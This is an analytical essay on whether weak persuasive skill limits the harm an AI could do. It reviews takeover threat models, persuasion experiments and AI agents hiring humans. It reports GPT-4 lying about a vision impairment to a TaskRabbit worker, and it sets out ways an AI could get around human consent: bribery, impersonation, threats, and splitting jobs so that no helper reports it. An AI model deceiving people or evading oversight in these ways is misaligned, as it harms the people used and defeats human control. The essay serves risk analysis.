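# Does AI need social skill to be dangerous? The assumption that human cooperation is a bottleneck

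## What the assumption says and where it appears

The social-intelligence bottleneck assumption is the claim that an AI's ability to win people's cooperation limits the harm it could do, and therefore that an AI that cannot persuade people cannot cause a catastrophe. The label is descriptive, since the idea usually appears in the literature without a name, as one step in a longer argument about something else.

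Those longer arguments concern catastrophic risk from AI, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events. Researchers who study these risks write threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI, or people using one, could cause serious harm. In many threat models, the AI exists only as software and at some point needs someone who can do physical work, has a password or has the authority to sign a form. Under the bottleneck assumption, a system could be excellent at chemistry or at breaking into computers and still get stuck when it has to ask for help.

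### Four premises and a conclusion

Written out as an argument, the assumption has four premises:

- Dependence premise: every route to catastrophe includes steps that only people can carry out or permit.
- Influence premise: an AI can get those steps done only by changing what people believe or want, and not by paying, replacing or impersonating them.
- Skill premise: AI systems cannot move people far enough, even when people are listening.
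- Reach premise: manipulating many people requires attention and channels that an AI cannot get without human cooperation.

The conclusion is that weak social ability blocks catastrophe, however strong the AI may be at everything else.

The conclusion needs both the dependence premise and the influence premise. If either is false, the AI can get around people's consent. The conclusion needs only one of the other two, because an AI that lacks either persuasive skill or an audience can't convince people. But the reach premise is about many people, so it gives little reassurance about a plan that needs the help of only three. It also looks slightly circular, because the AI needs cooperation in order to seek cooperation. This isn't a fallacy, since an unknown politician has the same problem, but any access people give the AI in advance, for instance by opening a chat window every morning, weakens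 the premise.

A bottleneck protects what lies behind it only if every path runs through it. Picture three routes:

- AI → persuades a technician → gains access to a critical system → catastrophe
- AI → persuades officials → gains authority over that system → catastrophe
- AI → steals money online → pays contractors who ask no questions → catastrophe

An AI with poor social skill can't use the routes through the technician and the officials, but it can still use the route through the contractors. One open route is enough to defeat the conclusion, so showing that many plans fail for lack of persuasion doesn't establish that every plan does.

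Confidence that every route depends on persuasion has to be lower than confidence that a typical route does. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident, for each of five routes, that it depends on persuasion. If the five judgements are independent, the analyst's confidence that all five do is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. That number is only illustrative, because real judgements are not independent, and an analyst who misjudges one route will probably misjudge similar ones. There is also no complete list of routes to assess.

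### Sceptics and the alarmed use it differently

Two groups of people reason from this assumption, and they end up in opposite places.

Sceptics hold that the danger is small or distant because AI lacks the social skill it would need. An online essay, *Levels of superpersuasion*, comes close to this argument. It describes extreme persuasive ability as "one of few ways" that an AI without a body could work its way up to physical harm, and then doubts that the most extreme kinds of persuasion are possible. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could compose ten words that would make him kill himself: "Words don't work that way." But "one of few ways" allows for other routes to physical harm, so even this essay does not fully assert the dependence premise.

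*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, states the sceptical view more carefully. They think that people can keep control of advanced AI, "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". They treat limited persuasion as helpful, without claiming it is enough on its own, and also count on audits, monitoring and tight limits on what each system may access. Their case for control would therefore be weaker, but would still hold, if AI did become an exceptional persuader.

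People alarmed about AI largely accept that it would need human cooperation to be dangerous, and they expect it to develop the necessary social skill early. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, calls superhuman manipulation "a key capability in many of the earliest and most probable routes" to an AI takeover. The reasoning behind "earliest" is that an AI with its own factories and robots would have little use for human helpers, but an earlier AI without them must work through people, so its ability to do that becomes dangerous sooner than other abilities. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025), Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, similarly calls an AI influencing a human "a weak link or a critical juncture" in other risks, such as an AI's escape from its developer's computers.

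A sceptic who wants to conclude that catastrophe is blocked needs the dependence premise to hold for every route. Linch needs it to hold only for "many", and would still have a worry if it held for a few likely ones. A convincing threat model that bypasses people would therefore defeat the sceptical conclusion and leave Linch's mostly intact, though it would make persuasion less important to watch. Linch has moved some way towards giving persuasion less weight, adding a note that superhuman persuasion now looks somewhat less likely to come before AI research is fully automated, and that pausing AI seems a greater priority than it did.

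### From Bostrom's superpowers to Altman's prediction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea an influential form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. A reading-group summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, gives them as intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and steer what people do. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization.

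This list is evidence against the bottleneck assumption, although readers sometimes take its inclusion of social manipulation as support. Two of the six abilities, social manipulation and hacking, are listed as ways to escape human control, and a third, economic productivity, brings in money that could buy help. A commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion said that an AI could enlist human researchers either with overwhelming social manipulation or with ample funds and ordinary human social skill. Bostrom's chapter also allows that an AI with strong research skills might build the social skills it lacks. On that view, poor social ability would delay the AI, for a time that depends on its other talents.

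By then, writers on AI risk had already staged AI-box role-plays, in which one person acts as a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. Later, in an October 2023 post, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and said that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli reproduces the post and connects it to the fear that an AI could get humans to act on its behalf before it can act in the world alone.

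In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI may acquire all its missing superpowers during one burst of self-improvement, so there may be no long stage at which it is persuasive but otherwise limited. Altman's order includes that stage. The forum essay *Risks from AI persuasion* discusses whether dangerous persuasion would come before AI systems that strategically pursue their own goals. Its author later thought the essay focused too much on the order of events. On this later view, which does not depend on the bottleneck assumption, the larger danger may be a world that has solved the control of AI in some narrow sense but still lets persuasive technology do damage.

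### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

Altman's prediction assumes that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best human persuaders, which some people doubt. The question is whether persuasion is more like noughts and crosses, where two competent children draw every game and more intelligence doesn't help, or like chess, where there was so much room to improve on human play that machines long ago stopped losing to people.

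Narayanan and Kapoor put persuasion close to noughts and crosses, because they think humans are already nearly as good at it as the unpredictability of people allows. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". The restriction to self-interest is important to this prediction. They object that earlier tests of AI persuasion asked people whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice, or invited them to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do unprompted. Neither kind of test shows much about getting somebody to do something dangerous. They also concede that the prediction must allow for some advantage to AI, because it does not run out of patience as humans do.

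*Levels of superpersuasion* adds that superior intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow set of moves. A superhuman chess program allowed only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and an AI that can send only a few hundred words may be similarly constrained. Human persuaders also tend to offer things other than words, such as money, status, companionship or a ride in a nice car. History's great persuaders owed a good deal to circumstance as well. Rasputin's hold over the Russian court, for example, depended on the imperial couple's belief that he could heal their son.

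*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, says their prediction is already on its way to being false. It cites a controlled experiment from 2025 in which OpenAI's GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was more persuasive than humans in most one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. Neither quite addresses the prediction. Losing a debate doesn't harm a person's interests, so the experiment didn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against them. The suicides do involve the gravest harm to the person's own interests, but nobody compared the chatbots with trained human persuaders, and it is far from clear that the conversations included any skilled attempt to bring about a chosen result. The suicides are evidence that some people are very vulnerable.

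Much of the disagreement comes from people picturing different levels of persuasive ability. *Levels of superpersuasion* lists five, from lowest to highest: subhuman, ordinary human, charismatic leader, "hypnotic", and arbitrary behavioural control, at which the right noise makes a listener pick up an axe. The hypnotic level has two versions. In the first, people do things they would never normally do, by means nobody understands. In the second, an AI applies a charismatic leader's ability to very large numbers of people, with a separate appeal for each. The author would be surprised if anything more powerful than the second version were possible.

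Caplan's ten fatal words belong at the top of this ladder, well above what worries Linch. Linch disclaims hypnosis and impossibly good arguments, and asks readers to imagine an AI substantially better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. One can agree with Caplan entirely and still think Linch is right. The sceptics' strongest claim is that even Clinton's level of influence has more to do with the occasion than with the man. The record of ordinary influence gives them some support. *Risks from AI persuasion* found the evidence for existing techniques mixed, with no clear examples of easy and scalable ways to influence people. But that record comes from human persuaders using human methods, so it shows that persuasion at scale has been hard so far without establishing an upper limit.

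### Persuasion, manipulation and a fair bribe

El-Sayed and Brown (2024) argue in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that current definitions of AI persuasion are unclear, and that efforts to reduce harm focus on the outcome of persuasion at the expense of how it works. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) adds that definitions of persuasion and deception often rely on intention and belief. It is not obvious what either word means for a large language model, which produces text after training on vast amounts of it.

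Influence is the review's most general term. Gausen defines it as an AI convincing people to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, and in the narrow sense it means doing so with reasons the person can inspect. Manipulation bypasses people's judgement by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Social engineering is deceiving a particular person into giving access, information or approval. Lecture slides from Northeastern University list the usual goals as confidential data, a transfer of money and entry to restricted systems. Negotiation is bargaining between parties who want different things and each have something to offer or withhold.

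Social intelligence is the ability to understand other minds and act on that understanding, whereas the other terms name activities. It is one possible cause of persuasive success. An AI might also persuade people because it has more facts available, never gets tired, or can try the same appeal on a million people.

The boundaries are hard to apply in some cases. If an AI assistant briefs a minister on a proposed power station, every sentence in the briefing could be true and favour approval. This passes as persuasion in the narrow sense because the minister can inspect each reason, but the minister cannot inspect what the assistant left out. Linch includes the selective use of true facts in the worrying cluster, along with a subtler method from game theory in which the persuader chooses which true facts to look for.

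That method works even on a listener who reasons perfectly. Suppose the minister thinks the station has a 30% chance of being safe, and will approve it if that chance reaches 50%. The assistant proposes a safety test that every safe design passes and that three in seven unsafe designs also pass. The chance of a pass is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. Half of that 0.6 comes from safe designs, so a pass raises the minister's confidence to 50%, and the minister approves. The minister therefore approves the station 60% of the time, although it is safe only 30% of the time. Nobody lies, and the minister knows the test's error rates from the start.

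A flattering lie is easier to classify. For example, an AI might tell an engineer that only someone with her experience could safely skip the second sign-off, when it tells everyone this. This is manipulation because it combines a falsehood with an appeal to vanity. It is also social engineering because the aim is to get an approval.

In a fair bribe, an AI offers a contractor a generous sum to break a company rule, says exactly what it wants done, and pays as promised. It deceives nobody and exploits no special weakness, and the contractor weighs the offer before accepting. This is not manipulation, and it is persuasion by reasons only in the weak sense that money is a reason. Linch excludes "unskilled financial inducement" from persuasion altogether. It becomes a negotiation if the AI and the contractor haggle over the price.

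The bribe matters most for the bottleneck argument, because the influence premise is false if bribes work and do not count as influence. A defender could define "influence" to include payment, but then the skill premise would have to say that AI systems cannot influence people enough even with money, which is much harder to believe. The argument fails if the influence premise uses the broader definition and the skill premise does not.

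Ordinary speakers also make these distinctions, though the range they cover is much messier than three neat cases. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) sorted the ways people influence each other in dialogue into seven strategies and 42 techniques, and collected the views of 164 people in the UK on them.

### How an experiment measures persuasion

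Most of the evidence on the skill premise comes from randomised experiments, which Gausen regards as the gold standard. Cheaper tests, such as checking whether a model refuses manipulative requests or letting it talk to a simulated user, show whether the model produces persuasive text but not whether the text persuades anyone. That depends on the person, the setting and how long the person and the model have been talking.

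*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against experts such as champion debaters, and its design is typical of the better studies. Participants first rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuader or a control conversation. The conversations lasted two to ten exchanges, with a median of six exchanges and 14 minutes, and participants gave their ratings again at the end.

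The control group also chatted with an AI, but on a neutral, non-political subject. Researchers call this an active control. Ratings can change even without persuasion, because people answer a little differently the second time or feel friendlier after a pleasant chat. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they start, and the active control gives them a similar experience, so the remaining difference between them comes from the attempt to persuade.

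The result is a percentage-point effect, the difference between the treated group's average answer and the control group's on the 0 to 100 scale. If both groups start at 45, and the treated group ends at 56 and the control group at 46, the effect is 10 points, not 11, because one point of movement would have happened anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the same quantity with a statistical model instead of simple subtraction, to allow for starting opinions, the issue under discussion and some people taking part several times.

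An average effect of 10 points could mean that everybody shifted by 10 points, or that one person in ten swung from total opposition to total support while the rest didn't move. The average doesn't show which happened, so it can't be read as the share of people who changed their minds. The difference matters for a threat model that requires only one guard to open a door. What a point means also depends on the outcome being measured. In an experiment on charitable giving by the same team, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, so one percentage point was a penny per person.

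To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the control group's answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 10 points is 0.4 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average treated person would score higher than about 66% of the control group. On a question where the standard deviation is only 10 points, the same effect would count as much larger, at one standard deviation.

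Wardle (2026) notes that research on using language models to counter false beliefs has relied mostly on experiments like these, which treat persuasion as a short-term change in attitude. The bottleneck argument is about what people do, sometimes to their own detriment, so a large effect on a rating scale is evidence against the skill premise but doesn't refute it.

### Linch's tiers of ability

Percentage points say how far people moved. They do not say whether that is impressive, and for that one needs human persuaders to compare with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, offers four tiers, and admits that they are crude:

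- Median human: about as persuasive as an ordinary person.
- Median professional: a typical practitioner doing the job, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating.
- Peak human: the best people in their own field, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai in diplomacy, or Bill Clinton discussing politics in person.
- Superhuman: meaningfully better than the peak on several important dimensions.

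In October 2026, Linch estimated that AI persuasion, broadly defined, was somewhere between the level of the median human and that of the median professional. In December, Linch split this into two estimates, placing mid-2026 AI systems between professional and peak human level in laboratory conversations, but between median human and professional level in the wider world, where persuasion includes long relationships, social engineering and building movements.

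The top tier requires superiority on several dimensions, which no single experiment can show. An AI that beats every human opponent in a 15-minute typed argument has shown superiority on one. A diplomat also relies on years of acquaintance, a reputation for keeping promises and a sense of when to say nothing, and a before-and-after rating of a policy proposal measures none of these.

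## What an AI would need people for, and the ways to get their help

How persuasive an AI must be to be dangerous depends on what it needs people to do, and on whether persuasion is the only way to get it done. An AI that needed nothing from people could be dangerous even if it were terrible at conversation. No AI system was close to that position by late 2026, though AI systems depended on people much more for some things than for others.

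### What people still supply

An AI would most obviously need people for physical labour. Factories were already making humanoid robots by the thousand, perhaps by the tens of thousands, but they were not yet much use. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and delivery robots, debate why in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* In August 2026 a San Francisco woman tried a humanoid housekeeper that cost $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, but a human operator was controlling it remotely, as De La Cruz reported in *Present-Day Developments* (2026).

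Robots still lacked these skills in the autumn of 2026, partly because there was little data to train them on. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but the internet has no comparable record of how hands move. Komando (2026), in *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores*, describes companies paying people to wear a camera while they do housework. Tom's Hardware's *AI lab offers free plumbing and HVAC repairs across three cities* reports that one AI lab was giving away plumbing, heating and electrical repairs so that wearable sensors could record the repairers.

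Keeping the AI running takes far more labour than running any household. People have to maintain the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them. Making more chips means mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers and etching the wafers with specialised machines. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and would like somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them properly.

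But an AI doesn't need to persuade those millions of people to do their jobs. A technician turns up at the power station on Monday because the station pays her. An AI can therefore depend completely on people while needing them only to carry on as usual. Their work gives them leverage over AI only if enough of them discover that something is wrong and stop working at the same time.

Legal authority is a different kind of need, because better software doesn't supply it. On the website RentAHuman, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) can advertise jobs, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI employer of this kind as a person. The start-up Andon Labs faced the same limit when it put AI agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Its human founders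 signed the shop's lease, according to Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, and the company signed the café's, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026).

Credentials are easier to get. An agent can use any password or payment card that someone gives it, although it can't pass an identity check in its own name. It might also get a person to act for it through their own account. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 advertised tasks, all but one of them on RentAHuman, and found that 24.4% required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an account with an outside service. The study did not observe whether workers agreed.

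Finally, people have to leave the system switched on. They permit this by doing nothing, so an AI that seems useful, or that nobody is watching, doesn't have to persuade anyone, though one that has alarmed its operators might. A robot can't replace this permission, but an AI that had copied itself to other computers would depend less on any one operator's goodwill.

### Self-sustaining AI

Self-sustaining AI would need none of these things from people. Cotra, who calls it "self-sufficient AI", proposed the idea in January 2026 as a milestone to forecast. If every human suddenly died, a self-sufficient population of AI systems could keep making copies of itself indefinitely. The definition includes the mines, factories, power stations and robots as well as the software. An AI clever enough to run all of them would still not qualify if people had not yet put it in charge of them.

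Cotra thought that such a population might exist within five years and probably would within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it will never exist. These are personal judgements by two well-informed people, and they differ because of a few identifiable disagreements.

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether robots are held back mainly by their bodies or their brains. Cotra leans towards brains, in which case better AI would quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind, especially the hands, which have to apply the right force to pick something up without crushing it. He also says a robot is uneconomic if it goes back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. He gives the example of a delivery robot, a box on wheels that brings people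 lunch at four miles an hour. Six years earlier it had seemed ready to spread everywhere, with no obvious breakthrough left to make, but it still hasn't done so.

Cotra and Lee also have different numbers of robots in mind. Suppose that factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. Output would reach about 10 million a year after ten years, and 100 million a year after a little over 13. This growth would supply the millions of bodies Cotra talks of within the decade, but not the 100 million or a billion that Lee talks of. The calculation also assumes that the robots last, which Lee doubts.

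An AI may also need people for knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of that work, because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which very advanced AI invents microscopic machines that reproduce themselves. Lee and Cotra disagree about how likely that is, and it's hard to say.

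An AI may be dangerous before it is fully self-sufficient. Cotra asks about a weaker threshold, where an AI directs a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society through human bodies a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, since even if robots did 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody would still have to be there for the other 1%. The number matters because, as Cotra says, if an AI needed only thousands or hundreds of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

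Clark, in *Import AI 462*, argues that the most extreme doom scenarios require AI to have no further need of people, so its progress towards self-sufficiency measures how fast human leverage is declining. This is persuasive about extinction, since an AI that killed the people who ran its power stations would soon shut down. It is less persuasive about other catastrophes. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over and stay in control while still relying on people for key physical tasks. That reliance would not necessarily give people much influence, just as farmers seldom had much say under the kings they fed.

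Needing people in order to survive is also different from needing them in order to do harm. An AI needs power stations to keep running in the long term only if it has long-term goals. An AI pursuing a short-term goal has no such need, and neither does a person using AI to kill on a large scale. The premise that AI depends on people is therefore well supported, for now, for catastrophes in which AI outlives humanity. For other catastrophes, it has to be checked for each route, including those in which AI replaces the soldiers and officials a coup would otherwise need.

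### Six ways to get somebody to do something

According to the influence premise, if a route includes a step that only a person can do, an AI can get it done only by changing what that person believes or wants. Suppose an AI needs a caretaker to unlock a storeroom. It has at least six ways to go about it, and it can combine them.

In honest persuasion, the AI truthfully tells the caretaker that a pipe is leaking inside, and she can go and look. How much social skill this takes depends on how good the reasons are. If there is a real leak, one clear sentence is enough. If the reasons are weak, or she has something to lose by opening the door, the AI has to find out what she cares about and answer her objections.

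An AI might manipulate a caretaker by falsely telling her that her colleagues are blaming her for a delay. To do this well to a particular person, the AI has to recognise what worries her and judge how far to push. A crude version takes much less skill if the AI can send it to thousands of caretakers and needs only one to fall for it, but it can't do that when only one caretaker has the key.

An AI could impersonate someone in authority, for example by sending the caretaker a message that seems to come from her manager. She opens the door mostly because she thinks her manager is asking. The preparation is mostly research to find out the manager's name, how the manager writes and what request would seem normal, though the AI may also need to get into the manager's account. The impersonation is much harder if the caretaker rings back, or if the false identity has to last for months, as the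 fake identities once used on a software maintainer did.

Threats don't require eloquence either, but the AI must have something to threaten the caretaker with. Threats also give her a strong reason to call the police, so the AI needs social skill to judge who will give in quietly.

To hire a caretaker, an AI has to give clear instructions, offer reasonable pay and give the caretaker some reason to expect the money. Workers used to have to trust the employer to pay them. RentAHuman holds the money in escrow until the requester approves the work, so the worker can trust the website instead of the AI, and the AI has less need to seem trustworthy.

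Splitting a job means giving each helper a piece too small to reveal the whole. For example, one person unlocks a storeroom for a delivery, another leaves a box there, and a third collects it. This takes more planning than charm. A helper who sees nothing odd has no reason to object, so the AI needs only enough social understanding to predict what will look odd.

The influence premise explicitly excludes payment and impersonation. Threats belong with payment because both change the consequences of a choice without changing what the person values. Stretching "influence" to cover payment would not help a defender of the premise much, because the caretaker's case would then require only enough social skill to write a job advertisement.

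### AI agents that hire people

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Testers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, were examining what the model might do if it acted on its own. For one task it had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the answer.

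The model did lie to the worker, and people often tell this as a story about deception. But the worker was on TaskRabbit to earn money and was already dealing with the request when the question came up, so a one-sentence excuse was enough. A researcher also operated the web browser for the model. The test showed that a model could produce a suitable lie when it needed one, but not that an AI could find, hire and pay somebody by itself.

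Three years later, RentAHuman offered agents a direct software connection for doing that. Its front page advertises more than 787,000 profiles but gives no count of finished jobs. According to the founder's profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, the site had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue, or four cents per user, within two weeks of its launch.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public listings on the site on 20 February 2026. The listings had places for 12,049 workers in total, because a single listing might seek hundreds of people to follow a social media account. The median pay was $25. Requesters had filled under 1% of the places by one of the study's counts and about 2.4% by another. They had marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those recorded no filled places.

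It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI. Mehta and Deshkumar traced 99 of the 303 listings, or 32.7%, to channels designed for software. But people can use those channels too, and an AI can use the ordinary website, so the true share could be higher or lower. Some of the 99 look automated. One system posted seven listings that paid people to phone a named public library and send the answers to a web address where a program could read them.

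By 31 May the site had more listings but no clear sign of a thriving trade. YeckehZaare's searches returned 981 listings, nearly all from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531 of the 981, though that doesn't prove nobody did the work. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and those came from only 20 display names. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

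Of the listings with an agent or bot label, 75% required action in the physical world, compared with 44.7% of those with a human label. We would expect this difference if software hires people mainly for physical work. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis because a few busy accounts could have produced it and nobody has verified the labels.

There seem to have been enough willing workers. The February listings had drawn tens of thousands of applications, many for jobs where applicants couldn't check who or what the employer was. The figures were probably low because few agents had both money to spend and a reason to spend it on people. If so, they are weak evidence about whether strangers would refuse to work for an AI.

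Andon Labs provides better evidence, because its agents have managed people in real jobs. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the post, read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). At the San Francisco shop, another agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

The agents were not especially good managers. In its first week of buying stock, the Stockholm agent ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) relays the story in *5th May 2026*, along with the baristas' "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the agent's stranger purchases.

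In August, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had lost track of the lateness policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Luna issued warnings, but humans reviewed its decision and carried out the dismissal, Pandey reported in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026). The businesses had mixed results. PYMNTS described a boom in the café's first two weeks, while Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeated a newspaper's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

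The agents' poor social skill didn't stop them from getting ordinary work done, which matters for the influence premise. They forgot their own rules and became a joke to their staff, but people still came to work for them because the job paid properly and a real company backed it. Poor social skill might well have stopped them from getting anything stranger done, given how readily the baristas questioned an order for eggs.

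### A server in a rented office

The table uses an ordinary task to show where an AI would need persuasion. Suppose an AI agent has to get a server running in a rented office for a harmless purpose, such as storing weather records, and can spend money from its owner's account. "No person" means that nobody outside has to make a decision about the job, and "money only" means that someone does it as routine paid work.

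| Step | What it takes | How the agent gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare offices and choose one | An online search | No person |
| Sign the lease | A legal person to sign, and a landlord who trusts the tenant | Belief change, as well as money |
| Buy the server | An online order and a courier | Money only |
| Connect electricity and internet | Accounts with two suppliers | Money only |
| Put the server in place and plug it in | A technician for an hour or two | Money only |
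| Install the software | A remote connection | No person |
| Replace a broken fan in March | Another technician | Money only |
| Explain to the landlord why an empty office uses so much power | A believable answer | Belief change |

Only two of the eight steps require anyone to change their mind, and both involve the landlord. Dividing the job differently would change the count, but the technician and suppliers would still be doing what they do for every other customer.

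Even the landlord is easy to deal with if the agent works openly for a company. The company signs the lease, its accounts show that it can pay the rent, and the agent can answer the question about electricity truthfully. An AI acting without any human's knowledge would have a harder time. It would have to find somebody to sign, perhaps for a fee, and that person would be liable for the rent and so have good reason to ask what the office was for. The AI would then have to invent each answer and keep it consistent with the earlier ones. The same task therefore takes very little social skill with a legitimate backer and a fair amount without one. Andon Labs' agents have always had a backer, so their record is little evidence of how an AI that has escaped its owners would do.

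### Banks, platforms and suspicious helpers

The best defense of the premises also concerns money. It holds that an AI that pays for help still depends indirectly on human consent, because people control the money. Somebody opened the account the agent spends from, and the bank checked that person's identity and can freeze the account. RentAHuman can also remove a listing, and a landlord can ask for references.

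The argument supports the dependence premise, but its support for the influence premise is much weaker. A bank's identity check doesn't measure how persuasive the applicant is. An AI might pass it with stolen documents, avoid it by breaking into an existing account, or never face it because an owner has given it a card. If banks and platforms are what protect us, the bottleneck is access to accounts, and an AI's poor social skill shouldn't make us less worried about it.

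The other part of the defence is that paid strangers can ask questions, refuse, or report what they have seen. The TaskRabbit worker asked a question, and Andon's baristas objected. Simple checks by the platform might also catch a good deal of abuse. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven screening rules, including one that flagged any listing that moved the conversation to a private messaging service. The rules picked out 52 of the 303 listings, 51 of which the researchers had already judged abusive.

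But the TaskRabbit worker accepted the first excuse they were given. Workers on RentAHuman see the task but not its purpose, and they could not have learned from the site's labels who was hiring. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including every one that came through the software channels. Mehta and Deshkumar also accept that a careful requester could get past their rules by rewording an advertisement, and the site was not using those rules.

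Splitting a job makes each helper less suspicious but requires more helpers. Suppose three people could do a job, and each would see enough to have a 15% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. If the job is instead split among 30 people, each with a 2% chance of reporting it, that rises to 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, which is slightly worse for the AI. If each person's chance fell to 0.5%, the total would be about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that splitting helps only if each person's chance of reporting falls faster than the number of helpers rises. A report about one odd $25 errand may also lead nowhere unless someone can connect it to the other 29, which a platform that handles all the payments could do much more easily than any of the workers.

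The influence premise is false for errands like the technician's. It is more plausible for steps that make their purpose obvious. An AI can't split the signing of an emergency order into 30 innocent-looking tasks, and it would have to persuade, deceive, threaten or replace an official who would refuse a bribe.

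## How persuasiveness has grown with model size and training

An AI that needed a signature from an official who refuses bribes might have to persuade the official, and the skill premise is that AI systems aren't good enough at that. The premise is reassuring only if it is also true of future systems. The trend in persuasiveness therefore matters as much as the current level, especially whether AI automatically becomes more persuasive as developers build larger models.

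### Single messages and diminishing returns

An early large study suggested that persuasiveness mostly doesn't grow with model size. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 language models. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The smallest model had 70 million. The largest were GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose makers keep their sizes secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. They gave all the other models the same brief training in following instructions, so that any differences between them would come mainly from size.

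Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults each gave their opinion on one of the issues. Some first read a message from a model, others read one by a human writer, and a control group read nothing.

A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards its position. Persuasiveness rose only logarithmically with model size, by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters.

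If a model with 10 billion parameters moves people by 5 points, then on this curve a model with 100 billion would move them by 7.9 points and a model with a trillion by 10.8. Both steps add 2.9 points, but the first takes 90 billion extra parameters and the second takes 900 billion. Persuasiveness keeps rising with model size, but each extra parameter adds less than the one before.

Persuasiveness seemed to flatten even faster than a logarithmic curve would predict. Of the curves the researchers tried, one that levels off fitted best. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive than the 300-billion model. The logarithmic curve predicts gains of about 2.9 and 5.8 points instead. The levelling curve fitted only slightly better than the others,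 so the projection depends a good deal on a choice of curve that the data barely settle.

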